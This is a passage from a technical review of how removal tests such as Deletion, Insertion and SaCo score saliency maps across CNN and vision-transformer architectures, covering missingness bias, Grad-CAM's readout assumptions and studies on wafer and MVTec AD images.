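Showing only the top 30% of an image's pixels is the same as removing the bottom 70%. With the same fill, the Insertion curve is therefore the curve for removing the least relevant pixels first, read backwards, and the areas under these two curves are equal. Subtracting the Deletion AUC from the Insertion AUC gives the gap between the area for removing the least relevant pixels first and the area for removing the most relevant first. A reversed random ranking is still random, so the expected gap for a random map is zero for any network and fill.

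Faithfulness Correlation uses a correlation instead of an area. It draws many random sets of pixels of the same size, removes one set $S$ at a time from the intact image and compares the fall in the output with the sum of the map's scores in that set:

$$\mathrm{FC} = \operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}M_i,\; f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

$M_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image with the set $S$ removed. A correlation ignores scale, so a network whose confidence always falls half as far gets the same result. It also ignores any reaction to the fill that is the same for all sets, but a reaction that varies from set to set acts as noise. Suppose a map perfectly predicts the effect of lost evidence, and the reaction to the fill varies independently of that effect and by the same amount. The correlation is then $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. A network with an equally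 good map but no such reaction would score 1.

### What a random order adds

In this invented example, networks A and B (unrelated to the earlier A and B) classify equally well, and Deletion produces the following confidences. The "random" columns show the confidences when the test removes pixels in random order.

| Pixels removed | A, by its map | A, random | B, by its map | B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
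| 0% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Area** | **0.375** | **0.638** | **0.220** | **0.243** |

For A's map, the area is 0.25 × (0.49 + 0.60 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.01) = 0.375, where the first and last confidences count half. B has the lower Deletion AUC, but its confidence collapses whichever pixels the test removes, so the lower score does not show that its map is more faithful. B's map improves on a random order by only 0.023, compared with 0.263 for A's.

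Dividing each area by the network's starting confidence doesn't fix this, as B still has the lower value, 0.275 against 0.383 for A. Dividing by the area for the random order reverses the ranking, giving 0.59 for A and 0.91 for B. *EvalAttAI* (2023) scales scores in a similar way, setting random removal to 1, to compare an ordinary ResNet, one trained to resist adversarial examples, and a Bayesian CNN. Even then, the explanation methods that ranked best by Deletion could rank worst by Insertion.

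B's map could still be good despite its small margin. When removing a random quarter of the pixels already eliminates most of B's confidence, even a perfect map can do only a little better. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends also comparing a map with the best possible removal order, found by brute-force search. Suppose the best order had an area of 0.200 for A and 0.210 for B. A's map would then achieve 60% of the possible improvement over random and B's map 69%, which would reverse the comparison again.

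Finding the best removal order takes a lot of computation, and the search would also favour orders that exploit the network's reaction to the fill. Without the best order, the random curve at least shows whether the test can distinguish a good map from a bad one on a given network, and on B it barely can.

### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) examined one reason a network would behave like B. They removed 16 × 16 pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and compared a ResNet-50, which has 26 million weights, with a small vision transformer, ViT-S, which has 22 million. They trained both with the same basic image alterations, but matched them by size, not by accuracy.

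A CNN needs a value at every position, so Jain and colleagues blacked out the removed patches for the ResNet. A ViT can process any subset of its tokens, so for the ViT they deleted those patches' tokens and needed no replacement values. Deleting tokens is less straightforward in Swin, which merges neighbouring patches on a fixed grid.

As the researchers removed patches, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", because the pattern of black squares itself served as evidence for them. Its predictions also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least salient patches first. Once a quarter of the image was gone, its new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original class. The ViT kept its original prediction much longer, and when its prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the original.

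The effect on removal tests was severe. Jain and colleagues ranked patches in four ways: by the network's own LIME map, by the map of a network with the same architecture but a different seed, by the map of the other architecture, and at random. On the ResNet, all four orders changed the predictions at roughly the same rate, so the test couldn't distinguish the network's own map from a random one. On the ViT, the order from its own map changed the predictions most, followed by the order from the other seed's map, while the ResNet's order and the random one had little effect. Comparing the two networks' scores would have suggested that LIME explains the ViT far better, but the ResNet's poor result was at least partly due to the test.

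LIME also removes parts of the image, so the fill colour affects its saliency map as well as the removal test. When the researchers repeated LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, the highest-ranked patches agreed almost as poorly as randomly chosen ones.

To check whether the ResNet's maps contained useful information, they retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random. The test could now distinguish the ResNet's own map from the other three. The ViT's results hardly changed, which is good evidence that dropping tokens was already close to neutral before retraining. However, the retrained ResNet is a different network with new LIME maps, so this result doesn't establish that the original network's maps were faithful.

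Another ResNet, an adversarially trained ResNet, an Inception network and a VGG network gave results similar to the ResNet-50's. Filling the removed areas with the average colour, one random colour or coloured noise also gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias, but a person could still roughly recognise objects in a completely blurred image, so a fill that looks natural may leave evidence of the object behind.

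Even when Jain and colleagues blacked out the ViT's patches instead of dropping tokens, it was much less affected than the ResNet, though more than when they dropped tokens. Using the same fill for both networks therefore doesn't make the test equal, and using the most suitable form of removal for each means running two different tests. The form of removal can also change scores substantially within a single architecture. On the breast MRI transformer of Poolpol and colleagues, removing patches in random order gave a Deletion AUC of 0.355 with a black fill and 0.512 when the network ignored the patches altogether. In Jia and colleagues' wafer study, changing the fill reverses a ranking.

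A ViT that tolerates missing patches may also not tolerate other kinds of damage. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) replaced individual pixels in a photograph of a bird with the image's mean value. After they had replaced 30% of the pixels, a larger ViT's confidence had fallen by more than 0.9 under all three maps they tried, including a random one. Removing 30% of the pixels at random damages practically every patch because those pixels are scattered over the whole image, whereas removing 30% of the patches leaves the others intact.

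The shape of the removed area therefore matters as well as its size. Grad-CAM marks a compact region for removal, whereas gradient methods mark scattered pixels. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that both the lost information and the isolated pixels lower the network's score. To compare random and ranked removal more fairly, the paper first selects a region with Grad-CAM and then removes pixels within it in random order.

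### Ordinary and adversarially trained networks

Differences in confidence can also distort the comparison, even if neither network reacts unusually to the fill. Suppose two networks have maps of equal quality, but one is half as confident as the other at every step. The areas under its Deletion and Insertion curves will be half as large, so it will look better by Deletion, where low is good, and worse by Insertion, where high is good.

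*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compares twelve CNNs and nine explanation methods and finds much the same pattern. It includes five architectures in both an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Adversarial training repeatedly alters the training images slightly in the direction that most increases the network's error, so that the network learns to resist such changes. For each architecture, the researchers used 2,000 photographs that both versions classified correctly, and they replaced removed pixels with zero.

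The table gives values for the ordinary version first and the robust one second, averaged over the explanation methods. The last two columns roughly correct each area by dividing it by the network's mean confidence on the intact images.

| Architecture | Accuracy (%) | Confidence | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion ÷ confidence | Deletion ÷ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6 / 39.8 | 0.79 / 0.41 | 0.582 / 0.333 | 0.074 / 0.030 | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.094 / 0.073 |
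| GoogLeNet | 69.8 / 50.9 | 0.78 / 0.49 | 0.632 / 0.428 | 0.073 / 0.051 | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.094 / 0.104 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9 / 50.4 | 0.87 / 0.41 | 0.611 / 0.338 | 0.086 / 0.034 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.099 / 0.083 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 / 56.3 | 0.89 / 0.56 | 0.727 / 0.496 | 0.108 / 0.057 | 0.82 / 0.89 | 0.121 / 0.102 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 / 66.1 | 0.90 / 0.66 | 0.780 / 0.579 | 0.135 / 0.054 | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.150 / 0.082 |

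For all five architectures, the ordinary version scored better on Insertion and the robust version scored better on Deletion. The two versions of GoogLeNet produced visually similar maps for one photograph of a pay phone, yet the robust network's map still scored better on Deletion and the ordinary network's on Insertion. Across networks, mean confidence and mean Deletion AUC had a rank correlation of 0.88. Nourelahi and colleagues therefore advise against using either test to compare networks whose confidence differs.

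When the scores are divided by confidence, the robust version also does better on Insertion for all five networks, and on Deletion for four. This shows that the ordinary networks' lead on Insertion depends on their higher confidence. It doesn't show that robust networks have more faithful maps, because the study provides no random-order curves and the two versions differ in accuracy by 11 to 21 percentage points.

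Four of the networks have closer accuracies: the ordinary ResNet-50 (76.15%), the ordinary DenseNet-161 (77.14%) and two more ResNet-50s trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images (77.01% and 77.31%). Their mean confidences are between 0.89 and 0.91, so confidence can explain little of the difference in their scores. Their Deletion AUC ranges from 0.108 to 0.135 and their Insertion AUC from 0.727 to 0.796. DenseNet has the worst Deletion AUC, but the largest gap in Insertion AUC is between two ResNet-50s, the ordinary one and one trained on the mixture. As with the networks for X-ray diffraction, a change in training can matter as much as a change in architecture.

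### Networks that have seen missing patches

If a network performs poorly on images with black squares because it has never seen any, training it on such images should help. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) used this idea to build a test for comparing networks. They divided each ImageNet photograph into 16 patches and trained existing networks for another 30 passes through the data, replacing one random patch with zeros in half of the training images.

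The test then also removes only one patch at a time, so the network never meets a kind of damage it hasn't trained on. The position of the missing patch is random, so it gives away nothing about the class. If $P_m$ is patch $m$ and $s$ is the class score before its conversion into a probability, the result for one image is

$$r\Big(\Big\langle\sum_{i\in P_m} M_i\Big\rangle,\ \big\langle s(x)-s(x_{\setminus P_m})\big\rangle\Big)$$

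where $r$ is the rank correlation over the 16 patches. The average over all images is the in-domain single-deletion score. Because it uses only ranks, making a network more or less confident doesn't change it as long as the patches keep their order.

The extra training reveals how much networks differ in their sensitivity to a single missing patch. For each photograph, Hesse and colleagues deleted the patch whose removal did the most harm. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost. B-cos is a ResNet-50 variant designed to produce its own maps, and BagNet scores small pieces of an image separately and combines the results.

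| Network | Accuracy before and after extra training (%) | Points lost, before | Points lost, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 64.2, 68.4 | 16.9 | 13.2 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6, 72.1 | 35.2 | 25.8 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.9, 75.8 | 41.8 | 37.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1, 76.9 | 34.2 | 23.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3, 78.8 | 31.4 | 21.3 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 78.5, 78.5 | 31.1 | 20.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.4, 82.7 | 23.5 | 18.2 |

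Before the extra training, the accuracies of the ordinary ResNet-50 and the B-cos version were within a quarter of a point of each other, but removing one patch lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 34 points and the B-cos network's by 42. The extra training shrank the ResNet's drop by a third and the B-cos network's by only a tenth. Much of the ResNet's improvement probably came from reduced missingness bias, but the network may also have learned to rely on more of the image.

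On these retrained networks, the explanation methods generally scored highest on VGG-16, lower on ResNet-50 and lowest on ViT-B/16. Scores fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and most also fell when a ResNet-50 became wider. Removing batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's internal values during training, raised the score of every method examined. Removing the bias terms, the constants that layers add to their outputs, raised almost all the scores further. Depth, normalisation and bias terms had the same effects in VGG networks.

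More accurate networks tended to have lower best scores, but this trend doesn't show whether scores differ at equal accuracy. ResNet-152 and the wide ResNet-50 are a better comparison because their accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other. Hesse and colleagues found that gaining accuracy through depth lowered the score more than gaining it through width. The ordinary ResNet-50 and the B-cos version were 1.1 points apart in accuracy. The best method on the ordinary network, Integrated Gradients with a random-noise baseline, scored 0.255, while the B-cos network's own maps scored 0.314. Design therefore affects how well maps predict the effect of removing a patch, even at roughly equal accuracy.

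It's less clear that these differences are differences in faithfulness. The test removes one patch at a time, so it can't detect evidence that occurs in two places. If a network recognises a dog from either ear, deleting one may change nothing, and a map that correctly marks both will score poorly. ViT-B/16 lost less accuracy than VGG-16 from the worst missing patch. If its output also changed less when other patches were removed, small accidental changes would have more influence on the patches' ranking. BagNet's score of 0.797, far above the rest, fits this explanation because its output is close to a sum over separate pieces of the image, and single deletions describe that kind of network best.

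Hesse and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but argue that any explanation simplifies the network and that no single level of simplicity is correct. That argument is reasonable when ranking methods on one network, but when comparing architectures, the simplification may suit one better than another.

The second concern is that the test examines the retrained network, not the original. To measure the change, Hesse and colleagues compared the networks' confidences. The average difference was 0.049 between the original and retrained ResNet-50, against 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The Grad-CAM maps of the original and retrained networks were also much closer than those of the two architectures. But a different architecture is a lenient standard, and a ResNet-50 trained from a new seed would have shown whether the extra training changes the maps more or less than repeating the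 original training does.

The test is stable within its limits. Changing the fill from zeros to random noise or blur, in both training and testing, left the ranking of methods almost unchanged, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96. Repeating the extra training with five seeds also made little difference, although all five runs probably began from the same pretrained ResNet-50. A finer grid is less informative, because most methods scored between 0 and 0.06 with 64 patches.

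The training also changed which method ranked first on the ResNet-50. Without the training, Grad-CAM led with a correlation of 0.342, compared with 0.261 for Integrated Gradients with the noise baseline. The training lowered Grad-CAM's correlation to 0.236 but hardly changed that of Integrated Gradients. Part of Grad-CAM's original lead therefore came from how the network responded to unfamiliar images.

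### SaCo compares groups of pixels

Wu and colleagues propose a repair that requires no training. Their measure, SaCo, sorts the pixels by score and divides them into equal groups, usually ten. It replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value, restoring the others, and records the fall in confidence. Then it compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total score $s_i$ also causes at least as large a fall, the pair adds the difference between their scores to the result. Otherwise it subtracts the difference:

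$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}|s_i-s_j|}, \qquad \sigma_{ij}=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if group } i \text{ causes at least as large a fall}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the network's confidence by 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The first group has the highest score and causes the largest fall, so its pairs with the other two add their score differences, 3 and 5. The second group scores higher than the third but causes a smaller fall, so that pair subtracts its difference, 2. Dividing the total, 6, by the sum of the three differences, 10, gives 0.6. Halving all the falls wouldn't change this result, so the network's general level of confidence has little influence.

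SaCo gives random maps an average score of about zero. This is a clear advantage over four older removal measures, which sometimes scored random maps above established explanation methods. Across three datasets and three transformers, SaCo's rank correlations with the older measures were only 0.18 to 0.22, while the older measures correlated with each other at 0.48 on average. Wu and colleagues conclude that SaCo measures an aspect of faithfulness that the others don't. The low correlations are consistent with this, but they show only that SaCo measures something different.

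The number of groups also affects the result. On ImageNet, the method Transformer Attribution scored 0.57 with five groups and 0.29 with twenty, while ATTCAT went from 0.32 to 0.36, reversing their ranking. Comparisons of networks therefore need to use the same number of groups throughout, and should preferably be repeated with a different number.

SaCo doesn't remove missingness bias. The network's reaction to the replacement itself cancels out in a comparison only if it is the same for both groups. But the top group may be a compact region and the bottom group scattered over the background, and a CNN could react very differently to the two. Wu and colleagues tested only vision transformers, so their results don't show how large this problem would be when comparing a ViT with a ResNet.

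### Adversarial values as a fill

In May 2026, Hsieh, Fang and Wei, in *AIM* (2026), proposed replacing pixels with values from an adversarial copy of the same image. To make the copy $x^{\mathrm{adv}}$, they change the image in ten small steps, each in a direction that increases the network's error. The permitted change is just large enough that the complete copy reduces the network's accuracy to about chance. If the mask $m$ is 1 for the selected pixels and 0 elsewhere, the test image is

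$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot x^{\mathrm{adv}}$$

This avoids black squares, and full replacement reduces every network to about the same accuracy. The test measures accuracy instead of confidence, removes pixels in both orders (most relevant first and least relevant first), and expresses each loss of accuracy as a share of the loss under full replacement. The table shows averages for three CNNs on three image collections. The first number in each cell is the average loss when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and the second is the gap between the two orders. Explanations with higher values count as more faithful.

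| Ranking | Adversarial fill | Interpolated fill | Zero fill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.724, 0.533 | 0.800, 0.596 | 0.762, 0.555 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.672, 0.396 | 0.702, 0.430 | 0.843, 0.394 |
| Input gradient | 0.667, 0.362 | 0.713, 0.426 | 0.826, 0.314 |
| Random | 0.527, 0.000 | 0.535, 0.022 | 0.763, −0.001 |

When removed pixels were replaced with zeros, removing the ones Grad-CAM ranked highest did no more harm than removing random ones, and Integrated Gradients appeared to be the better method. Grad-CAM comes out well ahead when the score is instead the gap between removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first. This is probably because scattered zeros disrupt a CNN more than one compact hole does, whether or not the pixels mattered. Removing the least relevant pixels first reveals this effect, because the lowest-ranked pixels in a gradient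 map are also scattered, and removing them does a lot of damage too.

A random ranking is as likely as its reverse, so the expected gap for random maps is zero for every fill, however disruptive. A gap near zero therefore doesn't show that a fill introduces little bias, although Hsieh and colleagues treat it as evidence of this. The zero fill had a random gap of −0.001 on images, even though random removal caused 76% of the maximum loss on average, compared with 53% for the adversarial fill and 54% for interpolation. The lower loss under random removal is the better reason to prefer the adversarial fill to zeros, but it gives little reason to prefer it to interpolation.

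They also checked whether removing the most relevant pixels first ranks explanation methods in the same order as removing the least relevant first. On ImageNet with a zero fill, the rank correlations were −0.62 for a ResNet-50, −0.55 for EfficientNet-B0 and −0.31 for RepVGG-B0, so the two removal orders tended to favour opposite methods. The correlations rose to between 0.49 and 0.61 with the adversarial fill, and to between 0.76 and 0.82 with interpolation. Across the nine combinations of network and image collection, the adversarial fill gave the most consistent rankings in five and interpolation in four.

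Consistency doesn't show which fill is right. On audio spectrograms, signed input gradients had the largest gap of any method under interpolation (0.657) and almost none under the adversarial fill (0.003). An adversarial copy removes evidence for the correct class, but it can also add evidence for a wrong one where the network is easiest to mislead. Those places may differ from the ones the network used for its original decision.

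Each network also gets its own adversarial copy, and a network that resists attack needs larger changes before its accuracy falls to chance. Two networks then lose the same share of accuracy under full replacement, but the edits that cause the loss may not be comparable. All the image networks in the study were CNNs, so it did not test whether the adversarial fill would make a CNN's score comparable with a transformer's.

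## Why does an explanation method work better on some architectures than on others?

Every removal test scores a saliency map, which depends on the explanation method as well as the network. If Grad-CAM identifies the image regions a CNN uses but not those a transformer uses, the transformer will score worse, even if the removed regions are filled with perfectly neutral values and both networks rely on equally clear evidence. Whether Grad-CAM works on a network depends mainly on the readout, the last step from features to class scores.

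### What Grad-CAM assumes about the readout

On a ResNet, Grad-CAM splits the class score exactly among the positions, because each feature map's gradient is the same at every position and averaging it loses nothing. Other networks, such as VGG, feed each position of the final grid into later layers as a separate input, so the gradient can differ between positions. If a network with one feature map and two positions computes the score $S = 3H_1 - H_2$, and $H = (2, 4)$, the positions contribute 6 and −4 to a score of 2. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, 3 and −1, to get a weight of 1 and returns (2, 4). It ranks the second position above the first, even though the second lowers the score.

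A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each feature by its own gradient and returns the correct (6, −4). *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proves that for a readout like a ResNet's, HiResCAM gives the same map as the earlier method CAM, up to a constant factor. Grad-CAM does too, apart from its ReLU, so HiResCAM and Grad-CAM otherwise differ only where Grad-CAM's assumption fails.

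The exact split also requires Grad-CAM to use the features immediately before the averaging. In the standard DenseNet and Swin designs, a normalisation step comes between the last block of layers and the averaging. If Grad-CAM uses the features from before that step, the split is only approximate.

A ViT computes its score from the class token, which collects information from the patches by attention. In a simplified last layer, patch $i$ has features $h_i$ and receives the attention weight $a_i$, and the vector $u$ holds the weight of each feature for the class:

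$$S = \sum_i a_i\, u^{\top}h_i$$

Patch $i$ contributes $a_i\,u^{\top}h_i$ to the class score. With the attention weights held fixed, the gradient at patch $i$ is $a_i u$. Grad-CAM averages this gradient over all patches, which replaces every $a_i$ with the same number, so its map is proportional to $u^{\top}h_i$. Suppose $u^{\top}h_i$ is 2 for one patch and 3 for another, and their attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. They contribute 1.8 and 0.3, but Grad-CAM ranks the second patch higher. Attention rollout uses the attention weights but not $u^{\top}h_i$, so a patch that receives a lot of attention scores high even if its content has no effect on the class score.

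A real ViT also has no obvious set of feature maps for Grad-CAM to use. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in each transformer layer where the method could read features and two ways to weight them, by the gradient at the class token or by the average gradient over the patches. Across the 12 layers of a ViT-B/16, that makes 144 versions. For one photograph of a terrier, some versions highlighted the dog, others its surroundings, and a few looked almost inverted. Maps that used the patch average at the last layer could be nearly blank, which is consistent with the zero gradients at that layer's patches.

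Wall and colleagues read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to vision transformers (ViTs). Of these, 101 cited only methods designed for CNNs, and 26 justified the adaptation or cited earlier work that had made it. A published Grad-CAM score for a ViT therefore applies to one version of the method, and readers often can't tell which. Some of the choices made in adapting Grad-CAM matter little. In *LeGrad* (2024), including the class token in the gradient computation improved Grad-CAM's results only marginally.

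Grad-CAM suits Swin about as well as it suits a CNN because Swin averages its final grid of features. Rollout has no class token to trace in Swin. The choice between these two methods depends more on how a network combines its final features to make a prediction than on whether it uses convolution or attention.

The size of the final grid limits Grad-CAM on all these networks. For a 224-pixel image, the method typically computes a 7 × 7 grid of values and enlarges it by a factor of 32, so it can't outline anything smaller than a 32-pixel square. For a 64-pixel image, Swin's final grid is only 2 × 2. Smooth enlargement gives the centre of the image the average of those four values, so the centre can never score higher than everywhere else. Grad-CAM therefore can't single out an object there, even if the network relied on it.

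### Four networks on semiconductor wafers

The wafer study described in the opening section used images of this size. Its researchers trained four architectures from scratch, with three seeds each, on 64 × 64 maps that show which chips on a semiconductor wafer have failed. The networks sorted the maps into nine classes, eight for failure patterns and one for no pattern. The researchers then explained 198 test wafers per seed, spread evenly over the classes, for a total of 594 maps per architecture.

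Each network received the method researchers usually pair with it, which was rollout for ViT-Tiny and Grad-CAM for Swin-Tiny, DenseNet121 and ResNet18+CBAM (a small ResNet with an added module that reweights its features). Deletion and Insertion filled masked pixels with zero, the value that marks the background outside the wafer. The last column of the table measures plausibility as the rank correlation between the saliency map and the positions of the failed chips.

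| Network and method | Balanced accuracy | Deletion AUC | Insertion AUC | Correlation with failed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.525 | 0.511 | 0.015 |
| ResNet18+CBAM, Grad-CAM | 0.901 | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.037 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.822 | 0.432 | 0.480 | 0.042 |
| ViT-Tiny, rollout | 0.799 | 0.211 | 0.693 | 0.318 |

ViT-Tiny with rollout has by far the best scores, with the lowest Deletion AUC in eight of the nine classes. The exception is the class of wafers on which nearly every chip failed, where a map has little to single out. But ViT-Tiny is also the least accurate network, ten points behind the CNNs. A weaker classifier might rely on fewer and more compact cues, which would improve its scores on a removal test.

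To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison on the 140 of 198 wafers that all four networks classified correctly. The Deletion AUC was almost the same as before, at 0.216 for ViT-Tiny, 0.452 for Swin-Tiny, 0.499 for ResNet18+CBAM and 0.554 for DenseNet121. So ViT-Tiny's lead doesn't come from the wafers it got wrong, or from being scored on a different mix of successes and failures. The researchers conclude that accuracy doesn't explain the gap, but the test doesn't show this, because selecting wafers doesn't change the networks. A less accurate network may still use simpler cues on the easy wafers that every network gets right. Matching the networks on accuracy would require a ViT that reaches 0.90, or a CNN whose training stopped at 0.80.

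### The matched pair and three controls

DenseNet121 and ResNet18+CBAM are the only pair here with matched accuracy. Their Grad-CAM maps mostly highlighted different quarters of the wafer, but their average Deletion AUCs differ by only 0.030. The gap was 0.058, 0.002 and 0.034 in the three pairs of runs that shared a seed, so a single run of each could have shown almost no difference or nearly twice the average. The ranking also depends on which part of the deletion curve is compared. Removing the top 5% of pixels lowered DenseNet's confidence by 0.106 and ResNet's by 0.029, so DenseNet's maps look better at the start of the curve, although they look worse over the whole curve.

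The controls show why this small gap says little about faithfulness. The table gives Deletion AUCs for one seed of each network.

| Network | Usual method | Random order | RISE | Usual method, blur as fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

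Grad-CAM did about as well as a random order on both CNNs, so the comparison is between two near-chance results. The researchers ruled out some simple errors. The gradients were not zero, they came from the class score before it was converted into a probability, and removing Grad-CAM's final ReLU didn't materially change the ranking in pilot checks.

The failure is surprising because Grad-CAM's algebra should fit ResNet18+CBAM, where the method used the features that go into the classifier. The cause may be the coarse grid. In their standard form, both CNNs shrink each side of an image by a factor of 32, as Swin does, which leaves a 2 × 2 grid for a 64-pixel wafer. That would explain the maps that highlight a quarter of the wafer. Each of the four positions can also depend on the entire wafer at this depth, so an exact split of the score among them reveals little about which chips mattered.

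RISE ranks the pixels far better than the usual methods on all four networks. Its Deletion AUCs range from 0.091 to 0.130. That spread is 0.039, compared with 0.323 for the usual methods. All four networks evidently respond to small groups of pixels that RISE can find but Grad-CAM missed on three of the four. This is good evidence that the large gaps in the first table come mainly from the explanation methods.

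This result is weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, because RISE and the test both replaced removed pixels with zeros, so a missingness bias towards zeros would favour RISE.

The ranking changes when the fill is blur, with ResNet18+CBAM scoring best and ViT-Tiny close to the worst. The researchers suggest that blurring a few marked chips leaves much of a compact defect visible, which would penalise a sparse map like rollout's more than one that covers a whole quarter. That is plausible, but they report no result for blurring chips in random order, so ResNet18+CBAM may simply lose confidence faster on any blurred wafer. They repeated only the usual methods with blur, not RISE, so RISE's advantage could depend on the zero fill.

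With the same explanation method and the same matched pair of networks, changing the fill from zeros to blur increases the gap from 0.058 to 0.122.

### The same controls on photographs of defects

The researchers repeated the study on MVTec AD, a collection of 5,354 photographs of objects and materials such as carpet, leather and transistors. The networks classified each item as good or defective. All four were pretrained on ImageNet, and the researchers used one seed and 200 photographs of defective items. Overlap in the table is the area shared by the map and the marked defect, divided by the total area the two cover together.

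| Network | Balanced accuracy | Deletion AUC, usual method | Deletion AUC, RISE | Overlap, usual method | Overlap, RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 0.944 | 0.671 | 0.938 | 0.141 | 0.206 |
| Swin-Tiny | 0.937 | 0.509 | 0.709 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| ResNet18+CBAM | 0.919 | 0.413 | 0.886 | 0.133 | 0.165 |
| ViT-Tiny | 0.872 | 0.770 | 0.656 | 0.244 | 0.116 |

RISE doesn't remove the differences between networks here. Its scores range from 0.656 to 0.938, and on three of the four networks they are much worse than Grad-CAM's. Rollout on ViT-Tiny was the best combination on the wafers, but here it has the worst Deletion AUC of the usual methods, even though its maps overlap most with the marked defects. The accuracies of DenseNet121 and Swin-Tiny are within one percentage point of each other, yet Grad-CAM scores 0.671 on one and 0.509 on the other.

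The researchers suggest that the pretrained networks learned different features from ImageNet, so these features now matter more than the explanation method. Another problem appeared when they gave RISE a finer grid of masks and ViT-Tiny's Deletion AUC rose to 0.989. With 20 removal steps, an AUC that high is possible only if the network's average confidence in "defective" is still above 0.5 after the whole image is removed.

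A network trained to detect defects may well treat missing pixels as a defect. If so, it would give nearly every masked image a high score for "defective". The scores would then vary little between masks, and the maps RISE computes from them would be mostly noise. RISE's failure on MVTec AD would be a case of missingness bias, and the spread in RISE's own scores across the four networks would not show that they use different evidence.

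### The native-readout hypothesis

The researchers propose a native-readout hypothesis to explain their results, in which an explanation method's distance from the mechanism by which a network reaches its decision limits how well the method can do in a removal test. They consider rollout close to a ViT's mechanism because it reads the attention weights that carry information to the class token, and Grad-CAM more distant because it works backwards from gradients.

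The results on the wafers contradict the hypothesis if it is taken literally. RISE uses nothing inside the network, so its distance is the largest possible, yet it scored best on all four networks. The researchers respond that native readout is a principle of compatibility and does not guarantee the best result. On MVTec AD, even the order of the usual methods contradicts the hypothesis, since rollout comes last.

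The measure of distance is also debatable, because it is hard to see why rollout should count as more direct than Grad-CAM. For a network that averages its final grid, Grad-CAM can recover the exact terms that add up to the class score, while rollout leaves out the content of the patches.

Two experiments on ViT-Tiny tried to isolate the effect of direct access. Grad-CAM on the last layer had a Deletion AUC of 0.492, about the same as the 0.480 for a random order. The last layer's attention weights alone, without multiplying through earlier layers as rollout does, averaged 0.367 over three seeds, compared with 0.211 for full rollout. The researchers therefore attribute roughly 42% of rollout's lead over the CNN maps to direct access and 52% to its use of all layers.

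The second figure is informative because both measurements use attention on the same network. The first figure, 42%, depends on a version of Grad-CAM that was likely to fail. The ViT's Grad-CAM map in the published example is blank, which can happen with last-layer maps. A blank map ranks pixels arbitrarily, so the 42% measures how far last-layer attention beats an arbitrary order. A version of Grad-CAM applied earlier in the network might have scored much better.

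Resolution explains much of the same pattern. ViT-Tiny divides a wafer image into 256 patches, while Grad-CAM appears to have had four positions. On MVTec AD, where the images are 256 pixels wide, reduction by the same factor of 32 leaves an 8 × 8 grid, and Grad-CAM does much better relative to the other methods. Resolution can't explain all of it, because last-layer attention and full rollout use the same patches and differ by 0.156. Running the wafer networks on larger images would test how much of the gap depends on the grid.

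A method can fail on a network for structural reasons even when the network relies on evidence that another method can find. The Swin-Tiny results support this for the choice between Grad-CAM and rollout. Although Swin-Tiny is a transformer, its Grad-CAM maps behaved much like those of the CNNs on both datasets, performing poorly on the wafers and better than RISE on MVTec AD.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

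The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covers more architectures. Its eight networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and the researchers didn't match them for accuracy. They ran every applicable method on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with a pixel-by-pixel outline of each object. Each map explained the class the network had predicted.

Besides ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, they included five newer designs. PVT-v2 shrinks part of the patch grid before computing attention, MaxViT alternates between local windows and a sparse grid across the whole image, and MobileViT-v2 mixes convolutions with transformer layers. The two sizes of EfficientViT use linear attention, which avoids computing a weight for every pair of positions. With a simple function $\phi$ in place of the softmax, the output at position $i$ is

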